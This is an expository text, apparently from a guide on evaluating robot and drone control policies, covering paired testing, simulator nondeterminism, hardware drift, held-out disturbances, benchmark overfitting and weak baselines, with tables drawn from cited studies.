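Episode 12 can appear in both logs and still start from a different state in each run, which leaves the runs unpaired. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, shows how this can happen in LeRobot, a software library that runs LIBERO tasks. Islam ran four episodes side by side, ended two early and let the other two continue. The next four episodes should have begun from starting states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but they began from 20, 5, 22 and 7, most likely because the slots that finished early were reset more often and so moved further down the list of starting states.

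In a drone simulator with the same fault, a policy that crashed quickly would soon face different gusts from its rival in episodes with the same number. However, when all episodes in a run had the same length, Islam found no mismatch in 160 pairs. The tests used stand-in controllers with fixed episode lengths, so the study shows that the fault can occur, but not how often it has affected published results.

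Islam also gives an invented example of false pairing. With 40 correctly matched cases, one policy wins 8 discordant pairs and the other wins 2, for a p-value of 0.109. Matching the cases by episode number alone changes the split to 16 to 0 and lowers the p-value to 0.00003.

The remedy is to log the starting state the simulator actually used and compare the two logs before doing any statistics. A fingerprint, a short code computed from the full starting state and the first camera image, is a stronger check than a state number. The logs can also expose other problems. In another LeRobot mode, which runs one episode at a time, all ten of Islam's episodes began from state 0, so a tester would have had ten repeats of a single case.

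### The same wind field, different gusts

Even a correctly matched list doesn't push both drones in the same way. In Huang's simulator, the drag on the drone is

F = −C · (ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ + ω₄) · Rᵀ(v − w(x, t))

where C is a drag coefficient, the ω terms are the four rotor speeds, R describes the drone's tilt and heading, v is its velocity, and w(x, t) is the wind at its position x and time t. Apart from C and the wind field itself, everything in the formula depends on what the policy has done so far. Two drones that start from the same state receive different forces soon after their policies choose different motor speeds.

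The size of the effect depends on how far apart the two drones fly. In Leahy's gust model, with the 10 m length scale that Huang uses, wind fluctuations have a correlation of 0.90 at 1 m apart and 0.61 at 5 m. Two policies that both hold their position well therefore meet nearly the same gusts, but a drone that drifts several metres meets somewhat different ones. That difference is a fair part of the comparison, because a policy that lets the drone drift should have to deal with the wind where it ends up.

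A tester could make the disturbance identical by recording the forces from one flight and applying them to both policies, but this removes the feedback between the drone's motion and the wind. If a drone drifts downwind at 2 m/s in an 8 m/s wind, the relative wind is only 6 m/s. By Huang's formula, the drag then falls by a quarter if the tilt and rotor speeds stay the same. In the *Wind-Aware* simulator, where drag grows with the square of the relative wind, it falls by 44%. A replayed force leaves out this reduction. Replaying forces is a reasonable way to study the response to a known push, but a comparison of policies in wind should replay the wind field.

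Huang's most realistic wind is a 600-second record that the simulator plays on a loop, starting at a random point in each episode. Two flights face the same wind only if they start at the same point in the record. The record fits only 60 ten-second flights without overlap, so 100 cases drawn from it would provide less evidence than 100 independent cases.

Finally, the simulator may give different results when the same test is run again. *PhysLDM* (2026) explains that graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and a chaotic system can amplify the tiny differences until they are visible. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rolled a simulated steel ball into a stack of 27 cubes in seven GPU simulators. Despite identical starting conditions, the results varied substantially between runs and between parallel copies within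 a run. Colliding cubes are an especially sensitive test, and a hovering drone that touches nothing should usually be more repeatable.

Drone simulations vary in how closely they repeat. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of obstacle avoidance, the drone took different paths in repeated simulations of the same test, and borderline cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Timing can cause such differences, as can rounding. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists event scheduling, image processing and communication delays between programs as causes. By contrast, an independent rerun of the simulations in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) matched the original results to within 10⁻¹², apart from the timing data.

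The company can measure the problem by flying B through the whole list twice. If 8 of the 100 cases end differently, then some of the 39 discordant pairs between A and B probably also come from variation between runs. McNemar's test remains valid, because equally good policies would still be equally likely to win each discordant pair, but pairing then narrows the interval less. Any single discordant pair is also weak evidence, since the result might reverse on the next run. Starting both policies from the same state when the gust arrives would remove some of the divergence. LIBERO-MAX does something similar with its shared action history, and a drone tester could use the same controller to keep the drone hovering until the gust begins.

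### Where a gain comes from

Discordant pairs can also show in which cases a new method does better or worse than the old one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested a change in how two robot-arm policies learn from recordings. One policy was built on the image-editing model Ovis-U1 and the other on the video generator Wan. The original policies learn to generate future images or video along with the robot's actions. The new versions, called JAM, learn to predict an encoded form of the future images instead. Each new version kept the same architecture, data and training budget as its original.

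All four policies attempted the same 1,506 tasks once each. The tasks come from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with seven kinds of disturbance.

| Built on | Only the original succeeds | Only JAM succeeds | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 89 | 310 | 14.7 | 12.2 to 17.1 |
| Wan | 111 | 250 | 9.2 | 6.8 to 11.7 |

Chance in which tasks were chosen can't plausibly explain either gain, since McNemar's p-values are below one in a trillion. But the gains are probably somewhat overstated, because each JAM policy here is the best-scoring of five versions on these same tasks. Variation between training runs looks small compared with the gains. Three runs of the Wan version scored between 64.3% and 65.0%, and three of the Ovis-U1 version between 79.5% and 80.4%, but Yu and colleagues don't report repeat runs of the original policies.

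The change helped the two policies against different disturbances, although the totals suggest that it helped both in much the same way. When the camera moved, the Ovis-U1 pair split 71 to 9 in JAM's favour and the Wan pair only 31 to 28. Both pairs faced the same 240 camera tasks, so the gains are about 26 points and 1 point. If the two gains are treated as independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from roughly 16 to 34 points. When the robot's starting position changed, the Wan pair split 45 to 10 in JAM's favour, while the Ovis-U1 version did worse than its original, falling from 54.8% to 49.2%. A developer who had tested only the Ovis-U1 pair might have advertised a method for coping with moved cameras, but the Wan pair gives almost no support for that claim. The two JAM versions predicted different encodings, so the training change was similar but not identical.

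Wan's success with moved cameras rose only from 24.2% to 25.4%, but 59 of the 240 tasks had a different outcome. As with HiMem-WAM in LIBERO-MAX, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The 28 losses would still matter to anyone who depended on those tasks.

### Tests on real machines

Nobody can replay a gust outdoors, and the machine itself changes between flights as batteries lose charge, propellers wear, or someone bumps a sensor. Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, measured the effect of such drift on robots at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another about 33,000 times over more than five months, with the same software and trained model throughout. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in successive periods with that of the last two weeks. Since nobody had deliberately changed anything, nearly all the intervals for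 the difference should have included zero, but only one did.

If the engineers had installed a new model at the start of week 13, they would have credited it with the best results in the record. More trials would not have prevented this mistake, because the success rate really had changed, for reasons unrelated to the model. When Bose and Kuang instead divided the same trials into groups at random, the differences from the baseline were no longer significant, because random assignment spreads good and bad weeks across all the groups.

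A comparison of policies should interleave their trials, as the Toyota researchers did on their real robots. The drone company should fly each policy once in every round, with a coin toss to decide which goes first, rather than fly A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If A always flew first, it might always have the fuller battery. The crew should also not know which policy is flying, since a pilot who expects B to recover may wait longer before taking over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that the person who writes the success criteria should not score the trials.

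Their own example combines these precautions. Two policies placed an energy bar on a tray. The evaluator didn't know the order of the trials and used image overlays to recreate ten starting states. Each policy attempted every state twice, over two days. The policies scored 13 of 20 and 14 of 20, but their failures were distributed differently across the states. Both failed from one state. From another, the first policy failed twice and the second succeeded twice, and from a third state the results were reversed. Two attempts per state are too few to prove a difference at any one of them, but the developer can use the results to choose which states to test again.

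Two outdoor flights a few minutes apart have roughly the same mean wind but different gusts, so pairing them by round improves precision less than it does in a simulator. Flying two drones at once would match the gusts more closely. The drones would need to be far enough apart to avoid each other's wake, and the company would have to swap the policies between the two airframes so that one policy didn't always get the better motors.

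Drift also makes old results a poor baseline. Policy O's 42% in gusts came from particular drones in particular weather, and O might score 35% or 50% today. Bose and Kuang recommend running the baseline alongside every new model and publishing the difference, because the success rate alone depends on conditions that nobody has fully measured. This takes fewer extra flights than it might seem, since one set of O's flights can serve as the baseline for both A and B.

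## Does the gain survive disturbances that training and tuning did not use?

A test that flies policies A and B through the same gusts can still favour B if B was trained on gusts of that kind. If the company used the same software to generate the wind for B's training and for the test, but trained A in still air, then B's 68% would be good evidence that B can handle this software's gusts, but much weaker evidence that it can handle wind in general.

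A gust generator has regularities that real wind lacks. In a steady wind of 8 m/s, for example, a 20 m 1-cosine gust always peaks after 1.25 seconds. If every gust in training has that shape, a policy with some memory of its recent motion can learn to lean into the wind and start levelling out after 1.25 seconds. This timing would raise its score in a test with the same generator, but the policy would level out far too early in a real gust that stays at its peak for five seconds.

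A held-out disturbance is a kind of disturbance that the developers used neither in training nor in choosing the final policy. New random seeds don't qualify, because they give the policy new gusts from the same generator. They expose only a policy that has memorised particular stretches of wind. Longer or stronger gusts of the same shape don't qualify either, but they show whether the policy copes outside its training range. A different kind of wind, such as the swirling air behind a building, is a better test of whether the policy can handle wind in general.

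### Training in one wind and testing in another

Developers can measure how well training in one disturbance carries over to others with a table that has training disturbances as rows and test disturbances as columns. They train the same method separately for each row and test every policy in every column. Huang's study uses this design. In a smaller invented example, the drone company trains three versions of B, each in a different wind, and flies each version 100 times in each of the three winds.

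| Trained in | Tested in discrete gusts | Tested in turbulence | Tested in a building's wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete gusts | 72% | 48% | 45% |
| Turbulence | 50% | 70% | 47% |
| A building's wake | 66% | 65% | 71% |

Comparisons within a column are the safest because every version faces the same wind. The gust-trained version's success rate falls from 72% in gusts to 48% in turbulence, but that drop alone could mean that turbulence is harder. The turbulence-trained version succeeds in 70% of the same turbulent flights, so the turbulence is manageable and the gust-trained version has not learned to handle it.

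A strong diagonal, with high scores only where the training and test winds match, means that each policy is robust only to the wind generator it trained with. The first two rows have this pattern. The gust-trained version leads by 22 points in gusts and trails by 22 in turbulence, an interaction of 44 points with an interval from about 25 to 63. It averages 46.5% in the two winds it did not train in. If a version trained in still air succeeded in about 45% of flights in each wind, gust training would have helped very little outside gusts.

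The wake-trained version does well in all three winds. In gusts it scores 6 points below the gust-trained version, but chance could explain that gap. Perhaps a wake contains both sudden changes and continuous fluctuations, so training in one prepares a policy for the other two winds. But each row is a single network, so the company would need to train several seeds per row to rule out a lucky run. It should also test in still air, since a version that flies better everywhere may have gained general flying skill rather than robustness to wind.

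In a flat table, all nine scores are about the same, and interpreting them requires a comparison with the version trained in still air. If the nine scores are near 70% and the still-air version scores 45%, training in any of these winds helps in all of them. That would be the best result for an operator, unless the three generators produce nearly the same wind. If the still-air version also scores 70%, wind training made no difference to the scores, and the test may be too easy to show one.

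### An audit of robot benchmarks

Published benchmarks can be as narrow as a gust generator. Jiang and colleagues used four diagnostics to audit five widely used simulated tests of robot arms (LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0). They checked whether a policy can score well without the ability the benchmark supposedly measures (shortcut solvability), whether claimed gains exceed chance (statistical significance), whether policies fit the test too closely (creeping overfitting), and whether training data collected near the test can replace generalization (data-source dependence).

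To look for shortcuts, they built a deliberately simple policy, called a probe, with 90 million parameters. It combines an image encoder with a small output network and cannot process text. Because LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed list, the probe can look up a learned code for each task instead. It succeeded in 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of attempts on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, where the best published scores were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands instructions, although a policy that does understand them would also score highly. The same approach worked much less well on RoboCasa, where the probe scored 18.8% and the best published score was 79.2%.

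Under the significance check, published averages were enough to prove only 19.8% of the record claims on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The last two percentages are higher partly because those benchmarks have fewer published results, so their scores lie further apart.

The evidence on overfitting comes mainly from CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm tries to carry out chains of five instructions at a table. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but in the official test they always start in the same places. Jiang and colleagues drew new block positions from the training range and left everything else unchanged.

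| Policy | Tasks completed out of 5, official positions | Redrawn positions | All five completed, official positions | Redrawn positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

X-VLA still ranked above GR-1, so its gain is real, but its lead shrank from 0.92 tasks to 0.64. About 30% of the original lead depended on the official positions.

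This tests for overfitting because the new block positions come from the training range. A policy that has learned the task over that range should handle them, so if it fails, its official score depended on the particular positions in the test. Failure on positions outside the range wouldn't show this, because even a policy that nobody had tuned to the test may be unable to extrapolate.

Redrawn positions may still be harder, for instance if a block lies at the edge of the arm's reach. The three policies lost between 21% and 25% of their completed tasks, and losses this similar could come from either harder positions or overfitting. Running a policy whose developers had never used the official test would help distinguish the two causes.

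Policies could also fit the exact episodes of a widely reused test. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states for LIBERO with the same software that had produced the official ones. Spatial Forcing went from 97.8% to 97.2%, SimVLA from 97.3% to 97.6%, and π0.5 from 97.6% to 97.4%, all differences small enough to be chance. New task sequences on CALVIN changed the average by at most 0.11 tasks. For these policies, the narrow range of test conditions was a much bigger problem than the reuse of particular episodes. The equivalent in the drone example would be a policy that does equally well with new seeds from the same gust generator but worse when the gusts vary in length.

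SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot setups in simulation, gives a more extreme case. In its block-stacking task, with the standard time limit, X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of 288 attempts and CogACT in 20.8%. When the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table, the scores were 31.3% and 22.2%, so X-VLA's lead fell from 39 points to 9, even though the training data includes stacked blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, and that the policies may assume every block is on the table.

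Developers can also raise a score by making the training data more like the test. Policies for SimplerEnv normally learn from recordings of a real robot, so a high score suggests that they can handle the change from real recordings to simulation. X-VLA's developers report 92 successes in 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate policy with only 22 million parameters for each of the four tasks, using 120 demonstrations per task recorded in the simulator within 2.5 mm of the official starting positions. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts, almost the same score as X-VLA's, without having to handle that change. B's 68% could also come from training in conditions close to the test, and readers can't rule this out until the company discloses what wind B trained in.

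### Choosing the final policy on the test

A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it, by using it to choose which network to report. Training usually produces a series of saved copies of the network, called checkpoints. Suppose the company flew ten checkpoints of B through 100 gust-heavy flights each and reported the best score. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 60%, the best score would average between 67% and 68%, assuming that chance affects each checkpoint independently. The ordinary interval around B's 68% doesn't correct for choosing the best of ten.

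Flying the chosen checkpoint in 100 new gusts would remove the luck from its score, which would return to 60% on average. But if the same generator produced the new gusts, the test would not show whether the company had picked a checkpoint that suits that generator. Choosing A the same way would make the comparison fairer, because both scores would contain a similar amount of luck.

LIBERO has no separate episodes for choosing a policy, so developers who select checkpoints by their LIBERO scores are selecting on the test itself. Jiang and colleagues reported their probe's best checkpoints to show that the benchmark permits this practice. Those checkpoints average 97.6% over the four groups of tasks, while the final checkpoints average 95.1%. The 2.5-point difference is larger than many claimed improvements on LIBERO. On the group with the longest tasks, selection raised the score from 88.0%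 to 92.4%. Some of that increase may be real, since a network can get worse late in training, but only a fresh test would show how much.

### Similar clean scores, different weaknesses

Two benchmarks add many kinds of disturbance to LIBERO, and both show large differences between policies with similar clean scores. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies with seven kinds of disturbance. The table gives success rates for four of the policies, including a version of OpenVLA-OFT that doesn't use the robot's wrist camera.

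| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | UniVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Moved camera | 59.7% | 16.8% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 50.3% | 6.6% |
| Instruction wording | 81.5% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 59.1% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 25.3% | 79.4% |
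| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 34.3% | 70.4% |

The clean scores differ by less than 3 points, but with a moved camera the gap between OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA is 55 points. No policy is best under every disturbance. UniVLA does worst with a moved camera and best with a changed starting pose, while π0 does well with image noise but almost always fails from a new starting pose.

OpenVLA-OFT's advantage with a moved camera was measured in a test that moves only the external camera, so a policy with a wrist camera still has one undisturbed view. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT falls from 59.7% to 16.8%. This result supports keeping a second camera, but the test does not measure what happens when the wrist camera is knocked out of place.

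A policy can also seem robust to a disturbance because it ignores the input that the disturbance changes. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, and its success on one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they named a different object as the target, its success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. Similarly, noise in a wind sensor would not affect a drone policy that ignored the sensor.

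*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies and 42 kinds of disturbance, 22 present from the start of the attempt and 20 introduced partway through. The table below gives results for the first group. "Observation" includes changes to the camera, and "command execution" is a single kind of disturbance. The average also includes categories that the table omits.

| Policy | Clean | Observation | Command execution | Robot setup | Average under disturbance |
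|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 35.7% | 86.7% | 98.3% | 68.7% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 87.5% | 55.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 65.1% | 0.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% |

When the tester disturbs command execution, 15 of the 17 policies succeed in at most 5% of attempts. The other two, LingBot-VA and X-VLA, succeed in 86.7% and 71.7%. FastWAM scores higher than π0.5 in clean conditions (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower on average across the disturbances (55.9% to 66.7%). It also scores lower than π0.5 when conditions change mid-task.

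Comparing the two benchmarks gives a rough test of whether robustness to a named disturbance carries over from one to the other. Robustness to changes in the robot's starting pose seems to carry over. UniVLA leads OpenVLA-OFT by 13 points on this disturbance in LIBERO-Plus and by 13 in the robot-setup category of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. The camera results don't carry over. When LIBERO-Plus moves the outside camera or adds image noise, OpenVLA-OFT does much better with its wrist camera than without it. In the observation category of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the version without a wrist camera is ahead, 67.6% to 46.3%, possibly because some of that category's disturbances affect the wrist camera. The benchmarks also use different tasks, but a reversal this large is a good reason to doubt a general claim of robustness to camera changes.

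*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's disturbances. Under LIBERO-Pro2.0's disturbances, it averaged 59.2%, compared with 59.3% for a version trained only on ordinary LIBERO tasks. Their clean scores were also close, at 92.1% and 92.5%. Training on one benchmark's disturbances therefore brought no visible benefit on the other's, even though both benchmarks change the camera, the starting pose and the wording of instructions. The comparison used only eight test tasks, so it could miss a small benefit.

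### Methods built for one disturbance

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning usually design a training method for one kind of disturbance. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field for testing each method in its own environments, which may suit that method. The benchmark has over 60 tasks and can disturb a policy's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself.

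They distinguish tests in which the disturbance is also present during training from tests in which it appears only afterwards. On a simulated running robot, the performance of PPO, a standard training method, fell faster with increasing noise if PPO had been trained without the noise. For the specialised methods, however, they report tests with the disturbance present in training. In two tasks, one involving a door and the other lifting an object, they changed pairs of features together, such as the object's position and colour. RSC, which is designed to ignore misleading links between features, held up better than ATLA, which is designed to resist corrupted observations. This result shows that RSC suits the disturbance it was built for, but it is little evidence of how either method handles disturbances that were absent from training.

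*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 disturbance settings, using five training seeds per method. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew more severe. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task.

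Chen and colleagues also disturbed a simulated hopping robot's observations, actions, physics and control timing. For two of the four disturbances, the best method was one designed for a different disturbance. DR-SAC, which varies the robot's physics during training, did best under both changed physics and delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against a second network that corrupts its observations, did best under both corrupted observations and disturbed actions.

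DR-SAC's result under delays is more interesting because its training did not include delays. Three of the five physics tests changed the strength of the robot's motors, and DR-SAC had already trained with motor strengths up to 10% above or below normal. The tests went to 20%, so they used a stronger version of a disturbance it had seen in training. ATLA-SA-PPO also succeeded with disturbed actions, which its training did not include, but it trained for about five million steps and DR-SAC for one million, so longer training may account for some of that success. Both results come from one simulated robot.

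A policy that copes with disturbances one at a time may not cope with them together. When Chen and colleagues combined changes in physics, noise and delays, ATLA-SA-PPO and the best method trained on fixed data both fell below half of their undisturbed scores, a larger drop than any of these disturbances caused alone. Similarly, a drone policy that passes separate tests with gusts, a heavy payload and a slow sensor may still fail when all three occur at once.

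### What a reader can check

A reader can look for these problems without rerunning anything if the report lists the training disturbances next to the test disturbances, rather than saying only that a policy trained with "randomised wind". Chen and colleagues do this for a simulated humanoid robot. Methods that trained with varied physics used friction coefficients between 0.2 and 1.1, body masses up to 1.3 times normal and delays of up to 60 milliseconds. The tests extended to a friction coefficient of 0.1, a mass of 1.5 times normal and a delay of 80 milliseconds. Of the 31 test conditions, six lie inside the training range, 18 on its boundary and five beyond it, and two are undisturbed. Most of the test therefore stays within what some of the policies had practised.

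The word "unseen" also needs checking, because it can refer to the task, the random seed, the strength of the disturbance or its kind. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reserves eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks for testing and releases disturbed versions of the other 32 for training. Because the split holds out tasks but not kinds of disturbance, a developer who trains on the released data and scores well has shown that the policy can handle familiar kinds of disturbance in new tasks. The equivalent for a drone would be flying a new route in familiar gusts. To support a claim about unseen wind, the company would have to keep a whole family of winds, such as building wakes, out of training and selection.

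Finally, the report should state how the developers chose the final policy, how many candidates they considered, and whether they fixed the rule before seeing the test results. Acceptable rules include "the last checkpoint" and "the best checkpoint on a separate set of gusts". Chen and colleagues use the last checkpoint for almost every method and name the exception, RFQI, which keeps its own rule of reporting the best checkpoint. The rule should cover the baseline too. If B is the best of ten checkpoints and O is the only one the company tried, some of B's lead comes from the larger search.

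A held-out family stops being held out once the developers change the policy in response to its results. They can still use it for tuning, but they need another family for the final test. That test may need more flights than the original one, because a lead often shrinks in unfamiliar conditions. If B's 27-point lead over A fell to 14 points in building wakes, the company would need about 200 flights per policy to detect it, instead of 53.

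## Could a weak baseline or the scoring have produced the gain?

Even a large test in unfamiliar wind can mislead if the baseline is badly tuned or the scoring rule favours one policy. Huang's study of simulated wind has both problems, and it gives enough detail for readers to find them.

### The study and its main table

Huang wanted to know whether learned policies become more robust when they train in more realistic wind. The training conditions, in order of increasing realism, were still air, discrete gusts, random turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and the large-eddy simulation. Five networks trained in each condition with PPO, each for a million steps and with newly sampled wind in every episode. The windy conditions had matching mean speeds and turbulence intensities, so that only the structure of the wind differed.

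The two conventional controllers are a PID controller and a geometric controller, which calculates the required thrust and tilt directly from the errors in position and orientation. Both depend on gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. The table gives the percentage of flights that crashed and the root-mean-square distance from the target. The mean wind in the windy tests was 8 m/s.

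| Trained in | Still air | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices | Large-eddy simulation | Error in still air | Error in wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 0.31 m | 0.31 m |
| Gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.29 m | 0.29–0.30 m |
| Turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 0.31 m | 0.31–0.33 m |
| Vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 m | 0.29–0.30 m |
| Large-eddy simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 m | 0.29 m |
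| PID (no training) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.31 m | 0.87 m |
| Geometric (no training) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 m | 0.14–0.16 m |

### A baseline tuned for another drone

In still air, PID is about as accurate as the learned policies and never crashes, but in every windy test it crashes on every flight. Its drop is 100 points, while the learned policies' drops are close to zero, so a reader who saw only these rows would conclude that learning had greatly improved robustness.

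The PID controller used the simulator's default gains, which suit a 27-gram drone, but the racing drone is thirty times heavier. Huang entered the racing drone's mass and motor constants but did not change the gains, and PID lost control about 0.2 seconds into take-off, even at a mean wind of 4 m/s. The drone tipped over while still climbing to its hover height, so we can learn little from this result about how PID control handles gusts.

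The geometric controller is a stronger conventional baseline than PID. Huang tuned its gains once, on the racing drone in still air, and then kept them fixed. It never crashed, and in a wind with vortices it stayed about 1 cm from the target, while the gust-trained policies strayed about 10 cm on average. The gap between PID and the learned policies is therefore not evidence that learned control is more robust than conventional control. Huang accepts this, but also writes that controllers with fixed gains cope far less gracefully than learned policies in sustained turbulence. The geometric controller's results contradict that claim, because it has fixed gains and did better than any of the learned policies.

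PID's good score in still air suggests that the baseline works, which makes the mistake easy to miss. The methods section adds to that impression by describing the PID gains as tuned once in still air. Only the discussion makes clear that nobody re-tuned them for the heavier drone. A reader should check the whole paper for where the baseline's settings came from and which machine they were chosen for.

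PID's gains fit the 27 g drone. As turbulence gets stronger, PID reaches a 50% crash rate at a mean wind of 6.5 m/s, while the learned policies reach it at 7.4 to 8.9 m/s. PID still does worse, but the deficit is much smaller than if it failed in any wind at all. At 8 m/s, the geometric controller crashed in 0 to 10% of flights, compared with 36 to 58% for the learned policies.

Each conventional controller flew the racing drone ten times per test condition, not fifty as the table implies. Huang reports 7,290 flights in total, and learned policies flew 6,750 of them, which leaves 540 for two controllers across 27 conditions. No crashes in ten flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 31%. But the geometric controller had no crashes in any condition, and 270 flights without a crash lower that limit to about 1.4% if the risk is similar throughout.

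### How much a fair baseline changes the result

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found four earlier drone studies that compared a learned policy with a conventional controller. In all four, the developers had optimised only the learned policy for an explicit objective. Kunapuli and colleagues then ran their own comparison, in which a simulated drone with a fixed arm had to follow a moving target. They gave a learned policy and a geometric controller the same objective, the same kind of practice paths and the same information about where the target would go next. The learned policy's position error was 11.8 cm, and its lead over the geometric controller depended on how well they had prepared that controller.

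| Geometric controller | Position error | Learned policy's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Same preparation as the learned policy | 13.6 cm | 1.8 cm |
| Gains tuned by hand | 16.7 cm | 4.9 cm |
| No information about the upcoming path | 31.8 cm | 20.0 cm |

Withholding the path from the geometric controller made the learned policy's lead eleven times as large. When neither controller had the path, the learned policy did worse, with an error of 40.6 cm.

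A fair comparison can still leave the learned policy with an advantage. Kunapuli and colleagues varied the mass, inertia and thrust of an ordinary drone without an arm, using controllers that had not been exposed to such changes beforehand. The learned policy's score fell by 0.9 points out of a possible 15, and the geometric controller's fell by 1.4. This gain in robustness is modest but more believable than a 100-point gap over a PID controller set up for another aircraft.

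A learned policy can also be the weak baseline. Kunapuli and colleagues tested a policy that had been trained in a simulator without motor lag or thrust limits. When they added both, its error was 86 cm. The same kind of policy, trained with both, had an error of 16 cm. A developer who trained a new method in the better simulator and compared it with the first policy could easily credit the method with an improvement that came from the simulator.

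Tuning alone can reverse a ranking. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* compares four conventional controllers on a figure-eight path with a six-second push. With its original settings, a sliding-mode controller, which pushes the drone back towards a chosen pattern of motion, had the largest average error, 1.11 m. After the experimenters tried twelve settings for each controller, it had the smallest, 0.12 m. It also ranked first in 50 new test cases, and again when they tried 48 settings for each controller.

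Trying the same number of settings doesn't guarantee equal tuning effort, though. The experimenters had searched a wider range for one of the sliding-mode controller's gains. When they restricted that gain to the range used for the other parameters, the controller's error in the new cases rose from 0.13 m to 0.23 m, about the same as PID's. A report should therefore give the search range for each controller as well as the number of settings tried.

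Many developers use a drone's factory settings as the baseline. In *GustPilot* (2026), for example, a learned navigation policy and a new low-level controller fly a real drone through fan-generated wind of up to 7 m/s, and the baseline is the drone's default PID controller. This comparison is sensible for someone who would otherwise fly with the default, but it can't show that the new controller is better than a PID controller tuned for the same drone and wind.

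The company in the drone example should ask the same about policy O. Suppose it had trained O for an earlier, lighter drone. Retraining O for the current drone, with as much tuning as B received, might raise its success rate in gusts from 42% to 60%. B's lead over O would then fall from 26 points to 8, with an interval from about −5 to 21. B would perform as well as before, but the company could no longer claim that B's training method produced the gain.

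### Wind too mild to test the policies

The learned policies in Huang's main table crashed in 10 of 250 flights in still air (4.0%) and 41 of 1,000 in wind (4.1%). Since wind barely changed the crash rate, most of the crashes may have had another cause, such as a few poorly trained networks or unstable take-offs. A list of which networks crashed, and when, would help identify the cause.

A simple calculation shows why the wind mattered so little. To stay in place, a drone has to tilt until the sideways part of its thrust balances the wind. The required angle θ satisfies

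tan θ = wind acceleration / gravity

Huang estimates that an 8 m/s wind accelerates the racing drone at 0.5 m/s² and the 27 g drone at about 8 m/s². At those values, the racing drone has to tilt by about 3° and increase its thrust by about 0.1%. Its motors can produce more than four times the thrust it needs to hover, so it isn't surprising that they never reached their limit. The 27 g drone has to tilt by about 39°, much closer to the 60° that counts as a crash. It also needs 1.3 times its hovering thrust, and its motors can produce up to 2.25 times.

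Huang also attributes the small effect of training wind to the racing drone's spare thrust and to training that covered the full range of wind speeds. The second explanation can't fully account for the small effect, because the networks trained only in still air completed at least 90% of their windy flights without a crash.

The small drone's tests at 8 m/s are therefore much better for comparing policies. At 12 m/s the tests are no longer useful, because the wind is faster than the drone can fly and every controller fails.

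Kunapuli and colleagues had the same problem at the easy end of a different test, in which the drone with an arm had to catch a ball. They made the task harder by giving the drone less time before the ball arrived. The first learned policy in the table observes the position of the arm's tip, while the second observes only the centre of mass, as the geometric controller does.

| Time to catch the ball | Learned, observes arm tip | Learned, observes centre of mass | Geometric |
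|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |

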